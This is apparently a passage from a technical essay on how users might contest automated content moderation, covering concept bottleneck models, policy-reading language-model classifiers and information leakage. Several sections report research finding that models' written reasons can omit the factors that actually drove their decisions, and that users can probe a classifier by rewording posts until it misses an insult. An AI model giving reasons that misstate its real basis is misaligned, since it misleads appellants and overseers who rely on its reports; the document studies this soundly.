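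The third case is a plain data error. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would reveal the error only if it happened to mention that ratio. Huang and Grote offer a better solution, in which the bank shows Aisha its record and asks her whether it is correct.

Each of the three people needs a particular counterfactual out of many that are equally true. The number to check grows exponentially with the number of suspect features, because features can matter in combination. For example, a model might favour white men without favouring white applicants or men in general. The institution also has an incentive to pick the explanations that expose it least. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put their own questions to the model. Queries would have to be limited, because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the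 model or infer private information. People may also not know what to ask, so case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge would help them.

If a moderation decision depends on three yes-or-no concepts, there are only seven alternative combinations, and a user who knows the rule that turns concepts into a decision can work out the result of each without querying the model. With 20 concepts there are more than a million alternatives, but a user contesting one finding needs only the combination in which that finding is reversed.

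Letting users test reworded posts is riskier. Huang and Grote warn that people who know what would change a decision can use that knowledge to manipulate it. A loan applicant would have to change or misstate some financial facts, while a user who wants to insult a minority only has to try different words until the model fails to flag the insult.

### Writing the norms down

An earlier proposal starts from the rules instead of the model. In *A Framework to Contest and Justify Algorithmic Decisions* (2021), Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer presented Algocate, an interactive tool that uses norms to generate evidence for and against a decision. For the bus post, this approach would set the ban on dehumanising comparisons against the exception for condemnation.

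Freiesleben and colleagues consider the idea sound but hard to carry out, because it requires a complete logical specification of the norms and a ranking of how strong each argument is. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) proposes a related design but acknowledges that it works best where the rules are clear and depend little on the outside world. Meta's exception depends on whether a speaker's intention is clear, which is difficult to write as a logical condition.

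A concept bottleneck model avoids some of this work because it learns from examples how much each concept should count. In the toy model for the bus post, the large negative weight on "quoted to condemn" serves the same purpose as Algocate's ranking. But nobody has stated or defended the norm, so a badly learned weight can go unnoticed.

### Applying the framework to concept lists

Neither Freiesleben and colleagues nor Huang and Grote discuss concept lists. The discussion below extends their arguments by analogy, without a separate proof. It treats the concept values as the features and the final predictor as the model.

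| Error in the bus post case | Are the listed values right? | Closest kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system misses the quotation | No | Incorrect feature value |
| The system has no concept for quotation | Yes | Overruling evidence |
| The rule or threshold is bad | Yes | None of the three |

An explanation can reveal that the system misread a concept. In this example, the system finds a protected group and a dehumanising comparison but misses the quotation. The user points to the words "a man on the bus called" and to the sentence about shame as evidence of the quotation. Once someone corrects the finding, the toy predictor restores the post. It would also restore the post if the user could falsely deny either the group or the comparison. The user can't do this because a correction requires proof of the concept's true value, and the post plainly names a group and contains the comparison.

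This is Aisha's situation, and the list does what Huang and Grote wanted the bank to do: show the record and let her check it. But a debt ratio can be checked against bank statements, while "quoted to condemn" is an interpretation, and proving it means persuading a reviewer to read the post the same way.

**A missing concept.** Suppose the developers never included quotation as a concept, so the model looks only for a group and a comparison. Both findings are accurate, but the platform still removes the post. The user has to say that the post quotes the insult to condemn it and that the policy permits this. As with satire, correcting the listed values can't help, so a reviewer has to decide directly under the policy. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) observes that people can't contest an input nobody recorded. The list helps only if the platform says it is complete, because the user can then see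 that the system never considered quotation.

A concept can be on the list and still need outside evidence to judge, as with the Argentine poem that Meta removed. The moderator saw only one of the eight images, and the evidence for overturning the decision was in the other seven, so even a careful judgement about whether that one image condemned the slurs could have been wrong.

A bad rule or threshold can produce a wrong decision even when every finding in the explanation is true. Suppose the system reads all three concepts correctly, but training has set the weight on quotation at −0.5 instead of −3. The score is then 2 + 2 − 0.5 − 3 = 0.5, and the system removes the post. The user can spot the mistake only by comparing the result with the published policy, which allows quoting something in order to condemn it.

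Thresholds are even harder to see. A vaguer post might report the insult and add only that the bus went quiet. Reasonable readers might disagree about whether it condemns anything, so 0.3 could be a fair estimate for "quoted to condemn". That value puts the post just over the toy model's threshold of zero, so it is removed. A threshold of 0.2 would have kept it up, but the list shown would be the same. The platform may therefore apply its chosen threshold correctly and still remove a post whose author meant to condemn the insult.

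Some users will lose out wherever the platform sets its removal threshold. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that in every language studied, full automation would either remove large amounts of non-hateful content or miss a substantial share of hate speech. Objecting to that trade-off means objecting to the system's design. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems*, which concerns government decisions, says that a court can quash a decision based on wrong inputs, but that unlawful criteria or thresholds call for redesigning the system or temporarily stopping it. An appeal over one post can only reverse the decision on that post.

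The analogy with incorrect feature values also requires that the listed concepts determine the decision. Some models respond to corrections as they should. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), accuracy rose steadily as the researchers replaced more predicted concepts with true ones. But in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), perfectly correcting at most one concept per case raised an ordinary concept bottleneck model's accuracy from 83.9% to 95.2% and left a variant called ProbCBM at 87.5%. ProbCBM's internal codes for "present" and "absent" were nearly identical, so swapping one for the other barely changed its prediction. Leakage can also prevent the listed concepts from determining the decision.

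If the assumption fails for the bus post, changing "quoted to condemn" to "yes" might not restore the post, even though the user is right about the quotation. This matters less if a reviewer reads the post and applies the policy, because the reviewer can restore it whatever the model would do. If the platform instead enters the correction and reruns the model, the user can lose the appeal even after proving that the post quoted the words to condemn them.

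## How well moderation classifiers built on concepts work

The toy model for the bus post has three concepts, each chosen to fit a single rule. Developers of a real classifier have to choose concepts that cover a whole policy, then find the value of each concept in every post. How they do this affects what a user could later dispute.

### Where the concepts come from

People can label the concept values by hand, as they did for the x-rays that Koh and colleagues used. Annotators must make one judgement per concept for each post, and some judgements, such as whether the writer is quoting an insult to condemn it, take careful reading.

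A cheaper method is to ask a language model whether each concept applies to each post, but the number of queries grows quickly. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* that labelling 560,000 texts with 476 concepts this way would take about 267 million queries, so they measured the similarity between each text and each concept instead.

Developers can also let a classifier learn its own dimensions, which are numbers that rise or fall with some feature of the text. They then name each dimension by looking at the posts that produce extreme values. This method doesn't require posts labeled by concept, but the name is only a guess about what the dimension measures.

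### Adjectives scored by a language model

In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) built a classifier for hate speech and counter-speech (replies that oppose hate). The researchers chose its concepts with the help of social scientists. All of them are adjectives, such as "dehumanizing", "Islamophobic", "satirical" and "condemning".

For each post and each adjective, the system prompts Llama 3.1, an open language model, to judge whether the adjective describes the text. It uses the probability that the answer begins with "yes" as the score, because this probability stays the same if the prompt is repeated, while a written answer can change. A small network then weights the scores and computes the decision from them alone.

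The researchers compared this design with XLM-RoBERTa-large, a conventional language model that they trained on the same data to classify posts directly from their text. The scores below are macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and weights every category equally. A perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | What the classifier had to tell apart | Adjective model | XLM-RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
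| GermEval (German tweets) | Offensive and other posts | 0.781 | 0.786 |
| ELF22 (mostly Reddit) | Open and disguised trolling | 0.693 | 0.680 |
| HS-CS (Reddit) | Hate, counter-speech and neutral comments | 0.581 | 0.572 |
| CONAN (written for research) | Seven types of reply to hate speech | 0.630 | 0.746 |
| TSNH (YouTube) | Counter-speech and other comments | 0.739 | 0.781 |

On average, the adjective model scored 0.685 and XLM-RoBERTa-large 0.713, so the bottleneck lowered the score by about three points. It made almost no difference on GermEval and HS-CS, the two datasets closest to ordinary moderation. A hybrid that also gave the predictor a direct encoding of the post averaged 0.696. Its small gain comes from a side channel of the kind Koh and colleagues warned about, so the adjectives would no longer fully account for the decision.

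Good accuracy doesn't show that the concepts are the right ones. A replacement list written by GPT-4o contained only 23.8% of the experts' adjectives, even counting synonyms, but the classifier still scored 0.778 on the German tweets and 0.720 on the YouTube comments. Two platforms could therefore have about equally accurate classifiers and give users quite different reasons for the same removal.

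The list of adjectives also contains near-synonyms, such as "derogatory", "degrading", "belittling" and "devaluing". This is probably why scrambling the scores of one adjective at a time changed macro-F1 by less than half a point on average. If a user disproves one of these adjectives, the others may still support removal.

Some explanations look odd. The ten most relevant adjectives for a comment in the neutral category about a Chicago train line included "impious" and "unfair". In a mistake more worrying for the bus post, the system described a Reddit comment as "sexist" and "gender discriminatory" when, according to the researchers, those words fitted the earlier comment it was replying to. The reply was abusive anyway, so the decision was right. But a system that mixes up two speakers could flag a user for an insult that the user only quotes. The bus post might score high on both "dehumanizing"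 and "condemning", and neither adjective shows whose words it describes.

Fifteen of the researchers' colleagues rated the top five adjectives for a set of counter-speech examples. They considered 42% of the adjectives relevant, 30% possibly relevant and 28% irrelevant. These ratings measure whether the explanations sound reasonable, but the colleagues didn't have to find a wrong decision.

### Concepts that restate the verdict

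Sun and colleagues had ChatGPT propose concepts for each category. A second model scored how similar each training text was to each concept. The researchers then used each text's correct category to clean up the scores, setting a concept's score to zero if ChatGPT had proposed it for a different category.

This step raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on average across four datasets of reviews, news articles and encyclopedia entries. The resulting accuracy was close to an ordinary classifier's. On Yelp reviews, for example, the concept model reached 98.1% and the ordinary one 97.8%.

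The same step could cause problems in moderation. Suppose the training data includes the bus post, correctly labelled "allowed". ChatGPT would probably have proposed "dehumanising comparison" for the "hateful" category, so the clean-up would set that concept to zero for that post, even though the post contains such a comparison. After many examples like this, the concept would come to mean "dehumanising comparison in a post that deserves removal". This is a form of leakage, and a user who read that finding in a notice would mostly be reading the verdict again.

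Sun and colleagues tested toxicity in a small case study of a chatbot with four concept units. Two units recognise whether a user's request is harmless or harmful, and two control whether the reply is harmless or toxic. The chatbot classified requests with 99.96% accuracy, and its replies matched the chosen setting about 91% of the time. The researchers give no baseline for either figure, and requests to a chatbot are unlike posts on a social network. The bigger limitation is that "harmful" is itself the decision, so listing it as a concept doesn't explain why the request was judged harmful.

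Crowd workers rated how well the concept names in the review, news and encyclopedia models fitted the texts that activated those concepts. They gave an average of 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for an earlier approach. Sun and colleagues call this faithfulness, but the ratings mainly measure plausibility, because the workers didn't see how changing a concept affected a decision.

A different experiment tested that directly by switching off the concept "overpriced". This turned 2,726 Yelp reviews from negative to positive, so the concept did influence those decisions. According to a separate language model, 79% of these reviews clearly described something as overpriced. In the other 21%, the concept may have decided the outcome without clearly applying to the text. A concept list could help an appellant find this kind of error.

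### Dimensions with names added later

*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) tests learned dimensions on a much larger moderation task. The method attaches a small module to every layer of ModernBERT, a language model often used for classification. Each module computes 40 dimensions, and the final predictor receives only summaries of them. Training rewards correct decisions and penalises the model for spreading its evidence over many dimensions or duplicating it.

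The system was trained on 1.4 million comments from Civil Comments, a public dataset with toxicity labels, and tested on about 180,000 more. The bottleneck lowered F1 only slightly. On the main toxicity label, the system scored 0.708, against 0.716 for ModernBERT without the bottleneck. Averaged over six labels, including insults and threats, the scores were 0.579 and 0.594. Only about 22 dimensions were noticeably active, and the top ten accounted for 96% of the total activation, so the list is short enough for a reviewer to read.

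To check that the predictor used these dimensions, the researchers zeroed the ones that most supported a toxicity decision. The predicted probability of toxicity fell by 0.347 on average. When they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen dimensions, it fell by only 0.003.

This is good evidence that the predictor relies on the dimensions, but the random comparison is weak. The model uses about 22 of its several hundred dimensions, so a random selection mostly removes numbers that were already near zero. Removing random *active* dimensions would have been a harder test. The researchers also measured the effect only on comments that the model had correctly flagged as toxic, while the appeals that should succeed are about comments it flagged by mistake.

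The test doesn't depend on the dimensions' names. Two language models proposed a name for each dimension after seeing typical phrases and comments, and a third chose between the proposals. An automated audit with no human reviewers then checked 100 of the toxicity names against the evidence. It accepted 62% under a strict standard and 69% under a looser one, and its three passes agreed only moderately.

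Some of the rejected names would badly mislead a user:

- One name included "Negative Moral Character", but several of the comments behind it were expressions of thanks.
- Another included "Anti-Muslim sentiment", but the comments behind it were mostly crude sexual language. Comments about identity appeared mainly at the opposite end of the dimension.

Someone whose crude joke was removed because of the second dimension might spend the whole appeal denying hostility to Muslims.

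Names like these can sound right because language models write fluent summaries of almost any set of examples. The naming models were given a few texts from the extremes of each dimension and had to summarize them in a few words, even when the texts had little in common. The audit used the same kind of selection, so it could miss a name that fits the extreme examples but fails on ordinary posts. A better check would give people only the name and have them predict which new posts activate the dimension.

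A well-named concept can still lead to a wrong decision. The model gave the comment "What a load of rubbish!" a 0.93 probability of being toxic, mainly because the language was dismissive, although the correct label was non-toxic. The model identified the dismissiveness correctly but gave it too much weight. The commenter could hardly deny being dismissive, so they would have to argue that dismissive comments are allowed.

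### Reducing false alarms about identity terms

Toxicity classifiers sometimes flag harmless comments just because they mention a group. To reduce this, Ranjbar and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and learned a multiplier for each concept and label, along with a small adjustment to each label's overall score.

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. In comparisons where only the harmless comments mentioned a group, AUC rose from 0.905 to 0.934. Replacing one identity term with another changed the model's toxicity score about half as much as before.

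The same change also lowered AUC from 0.970 to 0.951 when the toxic comments mentioned a group and the harmless ones did not, and it lowered F1 on the main label from 0.708 to 0.698. A platform that adopted the change would probably remove fewer harmless comments that mention minorities but miss more attacks on them.

The adjustment required neither an appeal nor a correct concept name. This supports Douek's case for fixing systems and not only single decisions.

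### Classifiers that read the policy

A platform can also skip the concept list and give a language model the written policy and the post. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. OpenAI released two open models for this purpose in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. In the version that Mozilla.ai documents in *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the reply ends with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

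Unlike a classifier with a fixed list of concepts, a model given the whole policy can generate a rationale that mentions satire even if no developer listed satire as a concept. The platform can also change its rules without training a new classifier.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.829 for the larger model on a 2022 moderation dataset. In a harder test, the model judged 46.3% of texts correctly under several policies at once. OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. It also uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content its internal reasoning model should examine. If a platform did the same, the reasoning model's written reason would explain the verdict but not why the smaller classifiers had selected the post.

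Newer general-purpose models can do this work too. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several models the policy of the social network Bluesky and tested them on 4,000 posts that the researchers had labelled by hand. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system.

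Gemini scored higher because it caught more violations, 67% compared with 12% for Bluesky's system. But annotators judged only 55% of the posts Gemini flagged to be violations, compared with all of the posts Bluesky's system flagged. These percentages are rough because the random sample contained only about 27 violations. Still, a platform that switched to Gemini and removed everything it flagged could catch far more harmful posts but also face many more justified appeals.

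### Nothing forces the decision through the reason

In the bottleneck formula y = f(g(x)), the post x reaches the decision y only through the concept values. A policy-reading model has no such restriction. Let p be the policy and r the written reason. The model first produces r from x and p, and then produces the verdict from all three:

r = h(x, p)

y = k(x, p, r)

The second step still takes the post as an input, so the model could write a careful paragraph about whether the bus post quotes an insult and then return "violation" because of the word "cockroaches" alone. The reason can influence the verdict, but the design doesn't ensure that it does.

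A developer could restore the bottleneck by asking the language model about each concept separately and then applying a fixed rule to the answers to reach a decision. The adjective model does roughly this, but with a small trained network instead of a fixed rule. This makes the decision depend on the answers, although each answer still comes from an opaque language model.

Majumdar and colleagues also had models support their decisions with excerpts from Bluesky's 177-rule policy. Two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, cited similar rules when they agreed about a post, and their citations differed more when they disagreed. For example, when Gemma called a post rude and Qwen allowed it, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen tended to cite the exceptions.

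An excerpt like this gives an appellant something specific to dispute. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small policy-reading model, notes that platforms generally write frontline policies as black-and-white rules, so a cited rule can be almost as precise as a concept. But the pattern in the citations could mean either that the rules led to the decisions or that the models picked rules to match decisions they had reached in another way. To find out which, researchers would have to change or remove a cited rule and see whether the verdict changes.

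### How faithful written reasons are

OpenAI's report warns that the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given. The report doesn't measure whether this reasoning determines the model's verdicts.

Research on other tasks gives reason for caution. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Matton and colleagues as showing that the concepts an explanation names can differ from those that change the output. It also cites work showing that models' written reasoning leaves out hints they used. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such experiment, in which models gave answers based on stereotypes and justified them without mentioning the feature that had influenced them. A moderation model with the same fault could remove a post for mentioning a particular group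 but give "harassment" as the reason.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) has more encouraging results. It tested whether a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, so they do contain information about how the models decide. But an explanation can help predict a model's general behaviour and still misstate why the model removed a particular post, which is what someone appealing the removal needs to know.

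Even when a model gives the same reason as an expert, it may not have used that reason to make its decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model to decide whether to step in or stay silent. Agreement between the model's stated reasons and the correct ones rose from 0.378 to 0.474, but the paper warns against reading this as more faithful reasoning. The model may have learned which reasons people expect.

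Faithfulness is also hard to test. A natural method is to remove a cited factor and see whether the decision changes. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* points out that this fails when several factors would each be enough on their own. If a post contains two insults, either of which justifies removal, deleting either one alone doesn't change the decision, so the test would wrongly suggest that neither mattered.

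### From test posts to appealed posts

None of these experiments involved an appeal, and most of the scores are for final decisions. For contestation, how often an individual finding is wrong matters more. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues had no correct adjective values to check against, and Ranjbar and colleagues had no correct concept labels. The concepts in the chatbot test were the verdicts themselves. Readers can't tell from a published F1 of 0.78 whether a classifier recognises "condemning" almost every time or only half the time.

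As in the x-ray study, nobody in these experiments stood to gain from a false objection. A test that more closely resembled appeals would start with posts the system had flagged, include both true and false objections to its findings, and measure how often the final decision was right.

Majumdar and colleagues examined 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled and judged about 16% of them acceptable, which gives some idea of how many flagged posts might be worth disputing. They sampled equally from nine labels, so this isn't the error rate for the platform as a whole.

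All three concept-based systems ran on research datasets, not on a live platform. Bluesky does publish the labels its moderation service gives to posts, including "rude" and "intolerance", but these are closer to the name of a broken rule than to a concept-level rationale. Human moderators assign both labels, and Bluesky doesn't publish the detailed rules they follow. A user can see that a moderator judged a post intolerant, but not which findings led to that judgement.

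## Whether the displayed concepts are what drove the decision

Even with a concept bottleneck, the stated reasons can differ from what produced the verdict, because the predictor uses numerical values that the notice turns into words. Many different values can appear to the user as "Names a protected group: yes", and those values can vary with factors unrelated to naming a group, which is called leakage. When leakage changes a decision, the notice isn't faithful, even if every finding in it is true.

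### What leakage means

The usual definition relies on mutual information. I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and it is zero if A is no help in guessing B. Let Ci be the true yes-or-no answer for concept i, Ĉi the model's internal value for that concept, and Y the decision recorded as correct in the data. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two forms of leakage:

- between concepts: I(Ĉi; Cj) > I(Ci; Cj)
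- of the decision itself: I(Ĉi; Y) > I(Ci; Y)

Leakage between concepts means that the model's internal value for one concept contains more information about another concept than the true answer for the first concept does. Some overlap is expected and doesn't count as leakage. Posts with dehumanising comparisons usually name a group, so a true "yes" for one concept already makes the other more likely. But if the value for "names a protected group" rises whenever the model detects a comparison, that value will still reflect the original finding after a reviewer changes the comparison to "no".

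Leakage of the decision means that a concept's internal value predicts the decision better than the true answer does. Suppose every post in a collection names a protected group, and half of the posts break the rules. The true answer to whether a post names a protected group, G, is always "yes", so it gives no information about the decision, Y, and I(G; Y) = 0. Now suppose the concept's internal value is 2.6 for half of the posts and 1 for the others (some models use scores with no upper limit). Of the posts with the higher value, 80% break the rules, compared with 20% of the rest. Knowing the value reduces the uncertainty about the decision from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so 0.28 bits have leaked into a concept that should contain no information about the decision in this collection.

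### A correct appeal that fails

The toy model for the bus post computes 2G + 2D − 3Q − 3 and removes the post if the result is above zero. D stands for "dehumanising comparison" and Q for "quoted to condemn". Suppose the people who labelled the training data were too quick to mark posts in one dialect as hateful, so the encoder learned to raise G for that dialect. Suppose also that the author of the bus post writes in it.

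| Concept values | G | D | Q | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the model predicted them | 2.6 | 1 | 0 | 5.2 + 2 − 0 − 3 = 4.2 | Remove |
| With Q corrected | 2.6 | 1 | 1 | 5.2 + 2 − 3 − 3 = 1.2 | Remove |
| With Q corrected and G reset to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 + 2 − 3 − 3 = −2 | Restore |

The notice correctly shows G as "present". The user disputes Q, the reviewer agrees and enters the correction, and the model removes the post again. To get the post restored, the user would have to dispute a true finding, and nothing in the notice suggests doing so. Someone who wrote the same post in another dialect would start with G = 1, and the same correction would restore their post.

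In this case leakage matters only on appeal, because with G at 1 the original score would have been 1, and misreading Q was enough to remove the post. But leakage can also cause a removal by itself. If the model had recognised the quotation from the start, the score would have been 1.2, and the user would have received three true findings that, under the policy, should have kept the post up.

A platform could reset every value to 0 or 1 before recomputing the decision. That works in the toy model because its weights suit those numbers, but a model trained on unbounded scores has no fixed number for "yes". *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) describes the usual workaround, from Koh and colleagues, which is to enter the 95th percentile of a concept's values for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no". If more than one post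 in 20 has a G value of 2.6 or higher, the number entered for "yes" will be at least 2.6, and the reset will preserve the inflation.

### How the extra information gets in

Developers can train the encoder and the predictor separately or together. Joint training minimises the combined error in the concepts and the decision, so it can distort a concept value slightly if that helps the predictor enough to reduce the total error.

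Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues demonstrated this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), using the same knee x-rays as Koh and colleagues. They gave each model only one of the ten clinical concepts. When the predictor received the radiologists' true value for that concept, its typical error on the arthritis grade was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models, which had to estimate the concept from the x-ray, had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they achieved with all ten concepts. The estimates could lead to better predictions than the true values only if they contained other information from the x-ray.

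Models with separately trained parts had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, close to the errors for the true values. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that separate training might be the only method that works as intended.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that training the encoder first, with no knowledge of the final task, doesn't prevent leakage either. They trained a model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and removed every four and five from the data. The correct answer for both concepts was therefore always "no", so a predictor given only those answers could do no better than guess, with 50% accuracy. A predictor given the encoder's probabilities reached 69%.

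The probabilities helped because they are soft values, meaning they can be any number between 0 and 1. A soft value reflects how far an image is from the boundary between "four" and "not four", and this distance varies by digit. The same could happen with posts. An encoder whose predictions are less confident for unfamiliar spelling will give different values to posts in different dialects, even if nobody trained it on removals.

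Incomplete concept sets make leakage worse. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the right decision was "yes" if at least two were true. A predictor given the true answers to only two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875, while a jointly trained model with the same two concepts reached 0.999. The joint model's two internal values also contained information about the third concept, since each predicted it with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 would be guessing.

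A moderation model with no concept for satire could lower its "dehumanising comparison" value for jokes. This would leave more satirical posts up, which benefits the people who write them. But the value would no longer mean what its name suggests, and no notice would mention satire.

The model may also predict a concept from the wrong part of its input. Margeloiu and colleagues traced which parts of bird photographs affected each concept and found that "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird and "leg color" did not depend on the leg. They cautioned that the tracing methods may be poorly suited to these models. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports the same problem in models that predicted a bird's bill length without needing to see the bill. Such a model can still be right about the concept because bill length correlates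 with species. A moderation model might likewise infer "quoted to condemn" from a post's topic, without recognising any quotation. If a platform showed highlighted words next to each concept, those words could then have little to do with it.

### Yes-or-no values and side channels

An obvious remedy is to pass the predictor only yes-or-no answers, called hard values. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain why with a cat-and-dog classifier that uses the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true answers can't separate them. But a jointly trained encoder can give "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats and do the reverse for dogs, and the predictor can learn this code, which hard values can't carry. With probabilities, someone who correctly sets "fur" to 1 erases the code and may make the classification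 worse.

Models that must decide from a list of yes-or-no concepts are usually less accurate, for two reasons. The list may lack a concept that matters, and the encoder normally predicts each concept separately, so it can't use the fact that animals with fur don't have scales. Havasi and colleagues addressed the second problem by predicting concepts one after another, with each prediction based partly on the earlier ones. For missing concepts, they added a side channel of extra yes-or-no values that the model learns for itself. Operators can switch this channel off when the listed concepts must fully explain the decision.

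Hard yes-or-no values don't fully solve the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, chosen at random, captured more about handwritten digits than expected. The overall pattern in a long list of accurate answers can identify a kind of post even if no single answer names it. With hard values, though, the user can at least see every value used in the calculation.

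### Measuring leakage

The definition compares quantities that nobody can observe directly, so researchers have to estimate them. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, proposed a measure that can be written as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H(y | c) is the uncertainty about the decision that remains when someone knows all the true concept answers. H(y | ĉ, c) is the uncertainty that remains when they also know the model's internal values. To estimate the two, researchers train one classifier on the true answers and another on both the true answers and the internal values. If the second predicts the decision better, the internal values contain information about the decision that the true answers don't.

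Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure mainly on artificial data in which they controlled how much information leaked. In nearly all settings, the estimates fell as the leakage fell. They depended heavily on the type of classifier, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for a real amount of information. The measure therefore seems better suited to comparing two versions of a model than to certifying that a model doesn't leak.

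Almudévar and colleagues looked for leakage in five image collections and traced it to the training goal, which rewards each internal value for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing other information. In principle, a value could encode the entire image and still meet that goal.

To measure the excess, they left some known properties of the images out of the concept list. They then calculated how much of the uncertainty about those properties disappeared when the internal values were known as well as the true concept answers. They also built a stricter model by adding a penalty to training. A small network reconstructs each internal value from the true concept answer alone, and the penalty applies to whatever it can't reconstruct. The table gives results for the strictest setting.

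| Images | Leakage, ordinary network | Leakage, concept bottleneck | Leakage, strict model | Accuracy, concept bottleneck | Accuracy, strict model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects in varied positions) | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (colored shapes) | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday photographs) | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
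| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the three photograph datasets, the concept bottleneck leaked about as much as a network with no concepts. The penalty eliminated leakage on the simple images but reduced it only a little on CIFAR-10. It also lowered accuracy on every dataset, most sharply on MPI3D and Shapes3D, where the listed concepts only weakly predict the answer and the ordinary models had relied on the omitted properties.

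The concept bottleneck leaked even information that was useless for the task, removing 20.6% of the uncertainty about the orientation of objects in Shapes3D. Dialect could enter a moderation model's concept values in the same way, even if the training labels were unbiased. It would do harm only once the predictor learned to rely on it.

Almudévar and colleagues also found that correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error of ordinary concept bottleneck models. On the AwA2 dataset, where little information had leaked, corrections worked about equally well for every design they tested.

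### The case for allowing some leakage

Most of this research treats leakage as a defect to eliminate. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this is the wrong goal, because when a concept list is incomplete, the predictor needs the missing information and can get it only through leakage.

He calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions. Each internal value consists of the part that a correction overwrites, C̄i, and a remainder, Ri. R stands for all the remainders together, and X is the input.

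- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders preserve everything in the input that matters for the decision and that the listed concepts miss.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄i | Ri, Ĉother) ≈ I(Y; Ci | Cother), where "other" means all the concepts except i. Whatever concept i adds to the decision is in the part that a correction overwrites.

To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training step that replaces all the predicted concepts with the true answers and penalises the model if its decision is still wrong. This trains the model to combine corrected concepts with leaked information.

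He tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A separately trained model with little leakage identified 47.61% of the birds correctly. A model with the same 22 concepts and a side channel of 500 unlabelled values identified 73.31%. The second model's concept predictions were almost as good (an average AUC of 93.65%, compared with 93.90%), and it gained more from corrections. Without the extra training step, some leaky models hardly responded to corrections.

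The leaky model also seemed to use the concepts in a similar way to the non-leaky one. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in the predictor. The leaky and non-leaky models shared an average of 4.31 of the five, nearly as many as two non-leaky models that differed only in their random starting point (4.45). A leaky model trained without the extra step shared only 2.01 with the non-leaky one.

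This is good evidence that leakage and correction can coexist. It is weaker evidence about whether the displayed concepts explain the decision, since the five largest weights don't show how much the other 517 inputs contribute together. The side channel raised accuracy by about 26 percentage points, so it must have changed the answer for many birds.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are still useful, and that even a non-leaky model can't fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. The second claim blurs the difference between a bad decision and an incompletely explained one, which matters in appeals. A model that receives only yes-or-no answers to an incomplete list may decide badly, but those answers fully explain its decision. If it removes a satirical post, the notice gives the system's actual reasons, and the user can object that satire isn't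 among them. A leaky model might have used information related to satire but given it too little weight, and the same list wouldn't show that.

### Correcting only some of the concepts

The extra training step prepares a model for having every concept corrected, but appellants usually dispute only the one or two findings they believe are wrong. A reviewer with a long queue is unlikely to check the rest.

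Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) examined this situation in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. Espinosa Zarlenga is a co-author, so the paper refines his own proposal. The researchers call a set of corrections harmful if entering the true values increases the model's average error. They proved that this can happen even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency comes arbitrarily close to holding, and that the increase can be arbitrarily large. The proof constructs such cases, so it doesn't show how often they occur in practice.

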